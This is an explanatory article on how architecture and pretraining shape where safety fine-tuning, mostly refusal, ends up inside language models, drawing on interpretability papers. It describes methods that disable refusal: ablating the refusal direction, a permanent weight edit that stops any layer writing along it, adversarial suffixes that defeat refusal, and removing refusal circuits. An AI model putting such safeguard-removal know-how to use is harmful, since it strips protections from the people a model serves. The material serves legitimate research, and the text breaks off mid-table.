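# How architecture and pretraining shape where fine-tuned values end up in a language model

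## What does it mean for a trained value to have a place in a network?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Developers train one in two broad phases. In pretraining, the network learns to predict text from a very large collection. The result is a base model, which will continue any text but has not yet been trained to follow instructions or refuse requests. In fine-tuning, developers train the same network further on smaller and more selective data. Safety fine-tuning is the part of fine-tuning that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests or otherwise behave acceptably.

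Fine-tuning clearly changes a model's behaviour, but it is much less clear where in the network the change sits. The location matters in practice because a developer who knew it could inspect it after every update, protect it from later training, or perhaps choose it in advance, and an attacker could target it directly. One idea is that safety fine-tuning mostly acts through parts of the network that pretraining had already specialised for related content. If so, architecture and pretraining would largely determine where the trained behaviour ends up. Judging this idea requires some knowledge of the network's parts and some care with the word "where", which researchers use in at least three different senses.

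### The parts

The dominant design for language models is the transformer. It splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words), turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. This running vector is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, write its state after layer ℓ as a plain sum:

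h_ℓ = h₀ + (Attn₁ + MLP₁) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

Here h₀ is the token's starting vector, and Attn and MLP are the outputs of each layer's two sublayers. Because these contributions add, a researcher can remove or replace one and observe the effect on later layers.

The attention sublayer moves information between tokens. It has several attention heads working in parallel, each of which assigns a weight to every token so far and adds a weighted mix of information from those tokens to the current token's stream. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one token at a time. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) breaks the MLP down into neurons. Each neuron compares the residual stream with a fixed input vector and adds more of a fixed output vector the better the two match. GPT-2 medium, the small model the paper studies, has 24 layers with 4,096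 such neurons in each.

Many recent models replace the single MLP in a layer with a mixture of experts (MoE), a set of parallel feed-forward networks of which each token passes through only a few. A small router picks them. It multiplies the token's vector x by a learned matrix and converts the resulting scores into probabilities pₑ, one for each expert e. The k experts with the highest probabilities then run, and the output, as Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, write it, is

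y = Σ pₑ · FFNₑ(x), summed over the top k experts

With k = 2 and probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, the layer's output is 0.6 times one expert's result plus 0.3 times the other's. Because the two are added together, a measurement on the residual stream after the layer cannot determine which expert a signal came from.

A component is any separable part of the network, such as a layer, a head, a neuron, an expert, a router, or an adapter that developers add later.

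### How training alters them

Training adjusts the weights, the numbers in all these matrices. After pretraining, most developers begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference optimisation works from pairs of answers instead, one preferred and one rejected. A widely used version, direct preference optimisation (DPO), minimises

−log σ(β log P − β log N)

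where P is the probability that the model in training gives the preferred answer, divided by the probability the original model gave it, and N is the same ratio for the rejected answer. (β is a constant, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.) The loss falls as the model moves towards preferred answers and away from rejected ones, always relative to where it started. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes answers of its own, and a reward from a learned judge or an automatic check determines which of them become more likely.

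All of these methods can update every weight in the network. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a cheaper way to run them. It freezes an original matrix W and learns two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds:

new weight = W + BA

If W is 4096 by 4096, it has 16,777,216 entries. At rank 16, B is 4096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4096, so training adjusts 2 × 65,536 = 131,072 numbers, or 0.78% as many. Adding BA will still usually change every entry of W. The low rank limits the number of independent directions in which the update can act, here to 16 out of a possible 4096.

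### What stands in for values

Hardly any of this research studies values in the ordinary sense, and most of it studies refusal, which is easy to provoke and count. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) scored an answer as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI", and used a second model to judge whether the answer was unsafe. Other work uses toxicity as a stand-in for values. Lee and colleagues gave GPT-2 medium 1,199 prompts that tend to draw out abuse, and found that an automatic toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208 after DPO. Some studies train the opposite of a good value. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) fine-tuned models on bad medical advice or risky financial advice and counted how often the models then gave misaligned answers.

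Refusal is a narrow proxy for a value. Holding a value means acting on it across many situations, such as telling the truth when a lie would go unnoticed or weighing one person's interest against another's. Refusal is one act, and it can fail to track harm. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) ran SFT on the base model Llama-3.1-8B with a mix of ordinary and safety examples. The resulting model refused 59.6% of a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, up from 6.0%, while disguised harmful requests still succeeded 47.8% of the time. Most methods for tracing a computation also explain only the choice of a single token, as Barez and colleagues note, and behaviour that unfolds over a long answer remains hard to trace. Findings about where refusal is located therefore leave open whether honesty or fairness would be located nearby.

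### Three senses of "where"

In the most literal sense, a trained value's place is *where the weights changed*, which one finds by subtracting the old weights from the new. This requires a threshold for what counts as a change. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared public models before and after each training stage, treating differences below 0.00001 as no change. RL and preference optimisation left 68.5% to 96.0% of the parameters unchanged, while SFT left only 6% to 15% unchanged. The parameters that did change under RL and preference optimisation were spread about evenly across nearly all layers and matrices. These updates were sparse but had almost full rank, unlike the low-rank updates of LoRA. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) used a test fitted to the 16-bit number format of the stored weights and found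 the same gap, with 0.6% to 18.8% of weights unchanged under SFT and 36% to 92% under RL. But *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) tracked an RL run at 32-bit precision and found only 0.54% of the weights unchanged, which means that much of the apparent lack of change came from rounding.

A second sense is *where the network computes the behaviour*, meaning the components whose outputs determine whether the model refuses or complies. These may include components that fine-tuning didn't change, since a changed component earlier in the network can alter their input.

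A value's place can also mean *where an observer can read the relevant information*, such as the layers whose activations (the numbers a component produces on a given input) indicate that a request is harmful. The network might not use that information.

A toy network of three layers shows how these can differ. In the base model, layer 1 adds a signal of strength 1 to the residual stream whenever a request is harmful. Layer 3 contains a neuron that triggers a refusal if the signal exceeds 2, which never happens. Fine-tuning changes one weight in layer 2, so that layer 2 adds a further 1.5 whenever the signal is present. The total reaches 2.5 and the model refuses. The only changed weight is in layer 2, but an unchanged neuron in layer 3 turns the signal into a refusal. An observer could read the harmfulness of the request at layer 1 both before and after fine-tuning.

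### Four ways of looking

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to test what information they carry. Lee and colleagues trained one on the last layer of GPT-2 medium, and it distinguished toxic from non-toxic comments with 94% accuracy. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Later layers may ignore it, or the probe may be relying on something that merely correlates with toxicity. As a partial safeguard, researchers can train the same probe on random labels and see how much worse it does. A probe's failure is also only weak evidence that the information is absent, because it may be present in a form too complicated for a simple classifier.

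In ablation, a researcher sets a component's output to zero or to its average, or removes the part of the residual stream that lies along a chosen direction, and sees which behaviour disappears. If refusal disappears, the component was necessary for it on those prompts, unless the ablation simply damaged the model. To check for such damage, Barez and colleagues recommend ablating random components of the same size. If refusal survives, the component may still contribute to it, because other components may carry the same information or compensate for the loss.

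Activation patching copies a component's activation from one run of the model into another. The component's effect is some score of the output, such as the probability of a refusal, on the normal run minus the same score on the patched run. This is direct causal evidence for the particular contrast between the two runs, though a component with a strong effect can still be on just one of several pathways. Barez and colleagues say that a circuit (a small set of connected components) typically explains 60% to 80% of a behaviour.

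Patching has also found a real counterpart to the toy network. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) studied models that abandon a correct answer when the prompt contains a cue such as "I think the answer is B". They reset eight attention heads to the outputs those heads produce without the cue. In three models this reversed 69% to 92% of the switched answers, while resetting random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%. By the causal test, the behaviour depends on those heads. Yet when they copied the base model's query and output weights for the key heads into the fine-tuned model, it followed cues about as often as before, so those weights, at least, do not hold the difference that training made. Much of the difference made by the final RL stage appeared in the attention patterns of six layers just below the heads. When these patterns were swapped between the models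 from before and after that stage, each model's response to a suggested answer moved 61% to 73% of the way to the other's.

Steering adds a vector v to the residual stream while the model runs, h′ = h + αv, where α sets the strength. A common choice for v is the difference between the average activations on two sets of prompts. Arditi and colleagues used harmful and harmless requests to find the refusal direction, with which they could raise or lower refusal. If steering works, it shows that pushing along v is enough to change the behaviour. It doesn't show whether the model ordinarily uses v to produce that behaviour, or whether other directions would work as well.

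The best layer to intervene on need not be the one where the computation happens. Nguyen and colleagues studied a version of Gemma-2-9B that had learned to reason before deciding whether to refuse. Steering it towards refusal at the layers where harmful and harmless prompts differed most reduced successful attacks by 18.8 percentage points. Steering with the same strength at the layers with the largest patching effects reduced them by only 5.8 points. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) had found a starker result for facts in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. They used a form of patching to find the layers that carry a fact, then rewrote the fact by editing weights at various layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the patching result raised that only to 94.8%. These findings weaken the case for locating a behaviour first in order to protect or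 repair it.

### The reuse hypothesis and its rivals

The reuse hypothesis is the claim that safety fine-tuning acts mainly through components that pretraining had already specialised for related content. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) gave an early version of this idea for a skill, keeping track of which entity a text refers to. It found largely the same circuit before and after fine-tuning, and the improvement came from that circuit working better. Gupta and colleagues studied something closer to conduct, which is whether a model follows cues in chat. About 200 generic assistant examples, none containing a cue, made a base model follow cues as much as a model that had gone through SFT on 939,000 examples. So few examples seem unlikely to have built a mechanism from nothing. Resetting eight heads found in another model with the same base also undid 54% to 73% of the switched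 answers.

A rival view holds that fine-tuning builds new circuits. *TuCo* (2025) formalizes this view by treating the fine-tuned network as the pretrained circuits plus an added set. It defines fine-tuning's contribution at each layer as the fine-tuned layer's output minus the pretrained layer's output on the same input. But one can compute this difference for any fine-tuned model, whether or not it contains separate new circuits, so a large value is not evidence for this view over the others.

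The other rival view is that fine-tuning makes small changes throughout the network, so no short list of components accounts for the result. Lee and colleagues found that DPO barely changed any parameter of GPT-2 medium. The neurons that promote toxic words kept nearly the same weights but became less active, because many small changes across the layers shifted the residual stream away from the directions that activate them.

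| | In the base model | Under ablation or patching | In the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse | The components that will carry refusal already respond to harmful content | A few of these old components account for most of the refusal | Changes can be small, or lie upstream, if they alter what the old components receive or how strongly they act |
| New machinery | No component has a matching role | Removing the added parts brings back the base model's behaviour | Changes build the new parts and their connections |
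| Small changes everywhere | Related information may be present, but no small set of components is set to carry refusal | No small set accounts for much; the effect grows with the number of components | Changes are slight and widespread |

The weights column is the least useful for telling the views apart, because widespread changes can still act through a few components that existed before fine-tuning. The toxicity case seems to suggest this, and *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) tested it causally by patching only the toxic neurons. They accounted for only 2.5% to 24% of the reduction in toxicity. Shifts across four much larger groups of neurons accounted for the rest, which favours the diffuse view, at least for toxicity.

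Simple reuse also does not easily explain results that depend on the training method. *Beyond Static Interpretability* (2026) reports that, for four tasks on Mistral-7B, circuits located before fine-tuning missed shifts that fine-tuning later produced. Nguyen and colleagues started from the same base models and varied only the kind of safety training. In Llama-3.1-8B, the largest effect on refusal came from an attention head after plain SFT and from an MLP layer after training with written reasoning. Either new components or a different selection among existing ones would explain this difference, and only examining the base model can distinguish the two explanations.

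## Why would fine-tuning change components that are already active?

The formula for how far training moves each weight implies that learning should begin in the parts of a network that already respond to the training prompts. This is one argument for the reuse hypothesis, and it doesn't rely on experiments on refusal. Its strength depends on the optimiser, the length of training and whether the network has a router.

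### The gradient for one matrix

Training lowers the loss L, which measures how badly the model does on an example. The gradient of a weight is the rate at which L rises as that weight increases. Plain gradient descent subtracts η times its gradient from each weight, where η is the learning rate.

Consider a single matrix W that turns an incoming activation x into an output y = Wx. Backpropagation, which works from the loss back towards the input, delivers an error signal δ to this matrix, namely the gradient of L with respect to y. Since yᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼxⱼ, a small increase in Wᵢⱼ raises yᵢ by xⱼ times as much. The chain rule then gives

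∂L/∂Wᵢⱼ = δᵢxⱼ, or for the whole matrix ∂L/∂W = δxᵀ

This product of a column and a row is called an outer product. Column j of the gradient is the error δ times xⱼ, so if xⱼ is zero, the whole column is zero no matter how large the error is.

In the second matrix of an MLP, xⱼ is the activation of neuron j, and column j is that neuron's output vector. The gradient for the neuron's input vector contains another factor, the slope of its activation function. A ReLU neuron outputs zero for every negative input, so its slope there is also zero and neither vector changes. The smoother activation functions common in current models give an inactive neuron a small slope, and hence a small gradient. If harmful requests already activate certain neurons in the base model, refusal training will therefore at first mostly change what those neurons do.

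In an MoE layer, a token normally trains only the experts that the router selects for it. *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (He, Ding and colleagues, 2026) writes an expert's gradient as p, the probability that the router selects it, times the average gradient on the tokens that reach it. Over T tokens, the expert learns from about T·p of them. With 10,000 tokens, an expert at p = 0.4 learns from about 4,000 and an expert at p = 0.02 from about 200. Some training methods, such as DenseMixer, also send a learning signal to experts the router didn't select. According to *ProbMoE* (2026), DenseMixer does this with an approximate gradient that includes every expert's output.

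### A worked example

Suppose a router gives four experts probabilities of 0.56, 0.24, 0.15 and 0.05 and selects the top two. Many models then rescale the selected probabilities to sum to 1, as *Training Matryoshka Mixture-of-Experts for Elastic Inference-Time Expert Utilization* (2025) describes. Here the weights become 0.7 and 0.3, with exactly 0 for the other two. An error signal of size 1 at the layer's output reaches the four experts as 0.7, 0.3, 0 and 0. The third expert receives no gradient from this token, although its probability was not far below the second's. The router cannot correct this through the task loss either, because the weights depend only on the two selected scores, so its gradient can only shift weight between those two experts.

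Now take a dense layer with one output and two neurons, active at 2.0 and 0.1. Let the error be 0.5 and the learning rate 0.1. The gradients for the two output weights are 0.5 × 2.0 = 1.0 and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, so the weights fall by 0.1 and 0.005. On the same prompt the output then falls by

2.0 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.2005

The active neuron's weight changed 20 times as much as the other's, but this change has 400 times the effect on the output when the model processes the same prompt again. The effect is larger because the neuron's activation scales both the weight update and the update's effect on the output.

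### Why the change carries over to other prompts

A second prompt that activates the neurons at 1.5 and 0.1 would see its output fall by 0.1505, three quarters as much, without any training on it. A third prompt with the pattern reversed, 0.1 and 2.0, would see a fall of only 0.02. In general, if f is the model's output and ∇f its gradient with respect to all the weights, one small step of gradient descent on prompt x changes the output on prompt x′ by about

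−η · χ · K(x, x′), where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

and χ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output. K is the neural tangent kernel, an inner product that measures how similarly two prompts use the weights. In the two-neuron example it is just the inner product of the activations.

If fine-tuning moves the weights so little that ∇f stays the same as after pretraining, K is fixed too. The base model then determines in advance which other prompts will be affected by training on a given prompt. Training a model to refuse one request would affect a disguised version of it only to the extent that the base model processes the two alike. This may partly explain why Nguyen and colleagues' safety-trained Llama model refused many harmless requests that resembled harmful ones but often complied with disguised harmful requests, though other explanations also fit.

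### How small are the changes in practice?

The kernel view originally applied to infinitely wide networks with random starting weights. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) extended it to pretrained models in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They tested it on RoBERTa-base, a small language model, using 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per label. Regression with the pretrained kernel came close to real fine-tuning on 12 tasks. On 8 of these, fine-tuning also behaved roughly as the theory requires, with nearly fixed gradients and an output that changed nearly linearly with the weights. The thresholds were lenient, since a linear approximation passed if it recovered half of the improvement. The kernel did badly where the prompt gave the model little information about the task, as in a question-sorting task whose prompt was only a colon. The supporting theorem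 also assumes that a wide enough pretrained model can already solve the task when suitably prompted. That is a large assumption to make about refusal, because it comes close to assuming that fine-tuning reuses existing components.

Results on larger models support this. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation*, tracked the kernel while tuning Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B with LoRA on a financial task. Its overall size changed, but its cosine similarity to the starting kernel stayed above 0.99, which they interpret as the model mainly amplifying features it already had. However, a kernel with a cosine similarity of 0.99 could still contain a new component 14% as large as the whole, which might be enough for a narrow behaviour.

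Ordinary fine-tuning can also move the weights further than the task requires. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, added a penalty for distance from the pretrained weights while tuning RoBERTa with LoRA to judge whether sentences are grammatical. A moderate penalty cut that distance from 0.96 to 0.35 while accuracy stayed near 79.6%, so a solution existed much closer to the pretrained weights than ordinary training reached. The penalty also brought the model closer to its linear approximation.

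To measure how many numbers fine-tuning has to adjust, Li and colleagues in 2018, and Aghajanyan and colleagues in 2021 for language models, trained only a short vector z and set the weights to θ₀ + Pz, where θ₀ is the starting point and P is a fixed random matrix. A task's intrinsic dimension is the length of the shortest z that does nearly as well as full training. For fine-tuning, it can be very small compared with the number of weights. Malladi and colleagues explain that random projections roughly preserve the inner products that make up the kernel, so the restricted model learns much as the full model would. The same reasoning helps explain why LoRA works, including for safety training. But a random P spreads each entry of z across the whole network, so a low intrinsic dimension shows that the required change is simple but not where in the network it happens.

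### What Adam changes

Developers rarely use plain gradient descent. They usually use Adam, which divides a running average of each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. A weight whose gradient is always 0.05 therefore moves about as far as one whose gradient is always 1.0. Malladi and colleagues approximate the early steps of Adam by sign descent, in which every weight with a non-zero gradient moves by exactly η. In the two-neuron example, one step on the first prompt lowers the output by the following amounts under each rule.

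| Prompt | Activations | Gradient descent | Sign descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training prompt | 2.0 and 0.1 | 0.2005 | 0.21 |
| Similar prompt | 1.5 and 0.1 | 0.1505 | 0.16 |
| Reversed prompt | 0.1 and 2.0 | 0.02 | 0.21 |

On the training prompt, 95% of the effect still comes through the strongly active neuron. But the argument fails on the reversed prompt. The effect there is now as large as on the training prompt, because both neurons' weights changed by the same amount and the reversed prompt strongly activates the neuron that was only faintly active on the training prompt.

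The problem is smaller in real training, because a weight whose gradient keeps changing sign from one batch to the next has a small average gradient relative to its typical size, and so moves little under Adam. How far a neuron's weights move therefore depends more on how consistently its activity goes with the error than on how strong that activity is. A gradient of exactly zero also stays zero, so Adam does not train an expert that the router never selects. Exact zeros are rare in dense models, however. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, trained models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics and found that about 99% of parameters received a non-zero gradient at each step.

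### Routers can change what is active

Training can also change which components are active, which the argument does not account for. MoE developers often add a load-balancing loss, which penalises uneven use of the experts. *How Sparse Probability Maps Shape Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) points out that this loss, unlike the task loss, depends on the router's full set of probabilities. It can therefore raise the score of an expert that the router did not select. In the earlier example, the expert at 0.15 could overtake the one at 0.24 and start to learn. Updates in lower layers also change the router's input. The base model's routing therefore predicts where learning begins, but how well it predicts where learning ends up depends on how much the routing changes during training.

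He and colleagues show that developers can steer this process. They dropped the balancing loss, let little-used experts fall further out of use, and kept two experts permanently active. Those two received consistently larger gradients than the experts that were active only when selected. The little-used experts still mattered, since keeping only the most active 75% of experts reduced performance by more than 10%.

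### Which weights move

The gradient is the product of the activation and the error δ, so the error matters as much as the activation. When a model already gives the target answer a high probability, the error is small everywhere. Mukherjee and colleagues traced much of the gap between SFT and RL to the error. SFT on correct answers that the model itself had written left 91% of the stored weights unchanged, whereas DPO on answers unlike the model's own left only about 7% unchanged. A base model seldom writes refusals, so SFT on refusals written by someone else presumably changes many of its weights.

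RL runs from the same starting model also tend to change the same weights. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu and colleagues compared five runs that used different data and algorithms. In one layer, for any two runs, 55% to 60% of the weights changed by either run were changed by both, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance. They attribute this overlap to the structure of the pretrained weights. When they rotated or reordered the weights of two layers without altering what the network computed, the overlap fell to chance in those layers and stayed high elsewhere.

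Rounding may explain at least part of this. Miahi and Belilovsky point out that in the 16-bit format used in training, a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight is lost to rounding. At a learning rate of 0.000003, a typical Adam step is too small to change a weight of 0.01, which would need a step of about 0.00004. Smaller weights can be changed by smaller steps, and the same weights are small at the start of every run. Rotating a matrix also changes which of its entries are small. Zhu and colleagues found that small weights were over-represented among those that changed. The shared pattern of changes is good evidence that pretraining influences which stored numbers change, but it does not show that these numbers belong to components specialised for the training content.

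Longer training changes more of the weights. Starting from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, RL runs on mathematics or code left 45% to 54% of the weights unchanged, while long runs on mixed tasks left 36% to 38% unchanged. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) also found that RL changed more weights as training continued. But in a run that Zhu and colleagues tracked, the rows and columns with the most changes at step 240 still stood out at step 1,200, so the updates became denser in roughly the same places. We can't tell from counts of changed weights whether ∇f also stayed fixed. The kernel studies covered classification and domain tasks, but not long RL runs or training to refuse.

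### From weights to components

A more direct test is to create a specialised component and see whether related learning goes there. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) trained a small language model from scratch and let the word "California" update only the weights that write to one chosen entry of the residual stream in the middle layers. After training, the words most closely aligned with that entry included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", even though the method had not restricted their updates. Related learning had gone to the component that was already specialised, as the gradient argument predicts, although this happened during pretraining rather than fine-tuning.

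The evidence for fine-tuning is less direct. *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (2025) compared models from three families before and after specialised training and found that the patterns of active neurons barely changed. Fetterman (2026), in *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics*, used causal tests to show that a model tuned for security work classified scripts through attention heads that already did this in a general Llama model. But reuse isn't the only way to learn a new task. *Pay Attention to Small Weights* (2025) shows that in a simple two-layer network, updating the least active neuron can be enough and disturbs existing features less than updating the parameters with the largest gradients.

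Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report the most awkward result for the gradient argument in *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization*. They compared a mathematics model with a general model from the same family. They ranked every output channel (one number in a component's output) by how much its activation differed between the models, and again by how much its weights differed. The top 1% of the two lists overlapped by only 3.8% to 5.6%, where chance would give 1%. The gradient argument concerns activity before training, not differences in activity afterwards, so this result does not refute it. But most of the channels that behaved very differently were not the ones whose weights had changed most, so their inputs had probably changed instead. A correct prediction of which weights fine-tuning will change could therefore still miss most of the places where the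 model's processing changes.

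## Are the parts that refusal uses already in the base model?

If fine-tuning starts from components that are already active, it can reuse them for refusal only if the base model already responds differently to harmful requests. Base models do respond differently, since researchers can tell harmful requests from harmless ones by reading their activations. Some base models also refuse a fair share of harmful requests before any safety fine-tuning. It is much less certain that the components behind these early refusals also produce refusals after fine-tuning.

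### How to compute the refusal direction

Most of this work starts from the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues ran chat models (models that have been through instruction and safety fine-tuning) on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They recorded the residual stream at every layer, at each of the few tokens that separate the user's instruction from the model's answer. For one layer and one token position, the candidate direction is

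r = (mean activation on harmful instructions) − (mean activation on harmless instructions)

Each combination of layer and position gives one candidate direction, and the team tested them all on 32 more instructions of each kind. They chose the direction whose removal reduced refusal most, provided that adding it caused refusals and removing it barely changed the model's predictions on harmless instructions. They excluded directions from the last fifth of the layers because those might represent only the opening word of a stock refusal.

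To raise refusal, one adds r to the activation x at the layer it came from. To lower refusal, one removes whatever part of x lies along r, at every layer and every token:

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂, where r̂ is r rescaled to length 1

With x = (3, 1) and r̂ = (0.6, 0.8), r̂ · x is 2.6, so x′ = (3 − 1.56, 1 − 2.08) = (1.44, −1.08). The new vector has no component along r̂, and its component perpendicular to r̂ is unchanged.

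Both interventions worked in 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In Llama-3 8B Instruct, removing the direction cut the share of harmful requests refused from 95% to 1%. Adding the direction to Gemma 7B made it refuse to list the health benefits of yoga, on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous. The removal can also be made permanent by replacing every matrix W that writes to the residual stream with W − r̂r̂ᵀW, so that no component can write along r̂. This hardly changes scores on most tests of knowledge and mathematics.

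That edit touches every layer. Many attention heads and MLPs can write along the refusal direction, which is not itself a component. In Qwen 1.8B Chat, Arditi and colleagues identified the eight attention heads that wrote along it most. These heads normally attend to the instruction, but when a nonsense suffix that defeats refusal was added, they attended to the suffix instead.

It is also unclear what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues say it might represent harm or danger. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, found that much of it relates to declining in general. They wrote 213 sets of four matched requests: one that a model can't answer because it asks about something fictional or unknowable, one that it should refuse on safety or privacy grounds, and an acceptable counterpart to each. In six instruction-tuned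 models, the shift in activations from the acceptable request to the refused one pointed in similar directions for both kinds of refusal, with a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they agreed most. A probe trained on safety refusals also identified knowledge refusals with 80% to 86% accuracy, but a probe trained on knowledge refusals identified safety refusals with only 58% to 63% accuracy. So the "related content" in the reuse hypothesis might include text in which someone declines, as well as text about harm. None of the six was a base model, so this is only a suggestion about what to look for in base models.

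### The same direction before fine-tuning

In an appendix to their 2024 paper, Arditi and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning creates the refusal direction or the base model already has it. They took the direction from each chat model, ran both that model and its base model on harmful and harmless instructions, and measured the cosine similarity between the direction and the activation at the last token. In all four pairs, the base model's similarity was high on harmful instructions and low on harmless ones, much as in the chat model. They concluded that safety fine-tuning repurposes a representation already in the base model.

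In the base model, harmful requests already differ from harmless ones along the direction that the chat model will later use for refusal. An observer can detect this difference, but the experiment doesn't show that the base model uses it, and Arditi and colleagues wrote that base models do not refuse harmful requests. The signal they found in base models is better described as a harmfulness representation, which indicates that a request is harmful, than as a decision to refuse it.

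*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared base and post-trained models more broadly, with less clear-cut results. The researchers first tested factual knowledge by patching activations from a true statement, such as one placing Paris in France, into a run on a false one placing Seattle there, and recording which layers and tokens pushed the model towards answering "TRUE". For Llama-3.1-8B, the maps for the base and Instruct models correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven datasets. The direction that separates true statements from false ones also persisted after fine-tuning. On the Instruct model's activations, the accuracy of a probe built on the base model differed from that of the Instruct model's own probe by less than 4 percentage points on every dataset.

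Refusal behaved differently. Du and colleagues computed one refusal direction from each base model and another from its fine-tuned version. They then tested both directions on the fine-tuned version.

| Fine-tuned model | Harmful requests refused, no intervention | Own direction removed | Base direction removed | Harmless requests refused, own direction added | Base direction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
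| Llama-3.1-8B Instruct | 98% | 1% | 95% | 100% | 8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98% | 0% | 87% | 75% | 9% |
| Qwen-1.5-0.5B | 85% | 4% | 13% | 68% | 27% |

In the two larger models, the base direction has little control over refusal. A toy example shows how this result and the seemingly contradictory one in the 2024 appendix can both hold, since the two experiments test different things.

Suppose activations have two coordinates. The first is a harm signal, and the second is something unrelated that also happens to differ between harmful and harmless prompts in the base model. The average harmless activation is (0, 0) in both models. The average harmful activation is (1, 3) in the base model and (5, 0) in the chat model, because fine-tuning has amplified the harm signal. The chat model refuses when the first coordinate exceeds 3. Each model's direction is the difference between its harmful and harmless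 averages. The chat direction lies along the first coordinate, and base-model activations already differ along it, averaging 1 for harmful prompts and 0 for harmless ones. Arditi and colleagues reported this kind of result. But adding the base model's difference (1, 3) to a harmless activation in the chat model raises the harm signal only to 1, so the model doesn't refuse. Removing the base direction from a harmful activation turns (5, 0) into (4.5, −1.5), so the model still refuses. The cosine similarity between the two directions is only 0.32, even though the base model already has the harm signal.

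The example also suggests that transfer should work better from the chat model to the base model, since the chat model's difference contains a large amount of the harm signal. Du and colleagues report that Kissane and colleagues found this in 2024, when they used a chat model's direction to steer its base model.

There are further reasons not to conclude from the table that fine-tuning built a new mechanism. Removing the Llama base direction lowered refusal of harmful requests only from 21% to 17% even in the base model, so its failure to lower refusal in the Instruct model is weak evidence of a change. Adding the direction is a fairer test because it had a large effect in the base model, where it raised refusal of harmless requests from 1% to 59%. In the Instruct model, it raised refusal only to 8%. However, Du and colleagues took the Llama base direction from the fourth-last token and the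 Instruct direction from the last, with different prompt formats, which may explain some of the dissimilarity between them. Gemma is better evidence for a real change, because both of its directions came from the same layer and token position and the base direction still did little. In the small Qwen model, by contrast, removing the base direction eliminated most refusals, which suggests reuse.

### Refusal circuits in base models

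A shared direction does not establish which components produce refusal. In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for these components before safety training in Llama-3-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. The first two are base models. The third, according to the paper's section on settings, is the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, which the team chose because the base version did not reliably follow the prompt format. The Mistral results are therefore not direct evidence about pretraining.

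They use "neuron" to mean a single row of one of the three matrices in each MLP. Two of the matrices, "gate" and "up", compute the MLP's internal activations, and the third, "down", writes the result back to the residual stream. Switching off a row of gate or up sets one internal activation to zero, while switching off a row of down stops the MLP from writing to one entry of the residual stream. Llama-3-8B has more than a million of these neurons.

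Each neuron gets a mask, a switch that is either on or off. The model's weights stay frozen, and training adjusts only the switches. Since a switch has no gradient, each one depends on a continuous score q, and the switch is on when σ(q) exceeds 0.5. The backward pass ignores the threshold and sends the gradient straight to σ(q). The neurons left on form the candidate refusal circuit, and the loss has three parts:

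loss = L(refusals, circuit only) + L(harmful answers, everything except the circuit) + 0.05 × (size of the circuit)

Here L is low when the masked network gives a high probability to the stated kind of text. The first term rewards a circuit that can write refusals on its own, the second rewards one whose removal leaves a network that complies with harmful requests, and the last rewards a small circuit. Training used 100 harmful prompts, each with a refusal and a harmful answer, and stopped after 50 updates. The team then kept the highest-scoring neurons, 10,376 of them in Llama. They report that each circuit contains less than 1% of the model's parameters. However, the masks cover only MLP neurons, so the isolated circuit still runs with all of the model's attention heads.

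On harmful prompts from a dataset not used in the search, the intact models refused 48% (Llama), 35% (Qwen) and 16% (Mistral). The isolated circuits refused all of them, and the models without their circuits refused none. This test was small, with about 50 prompts according to the appendix. A larger test used 159 prompts from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and compared removing the circuit with removing the same number of random neurons from the same matrices.

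| Model | Refused, intact | Circuit removed | Random neurons removed | Unsafe answers, intact | Circuit removed | Random neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 55% | 0% | 38% | 48% | 91% | 49% |
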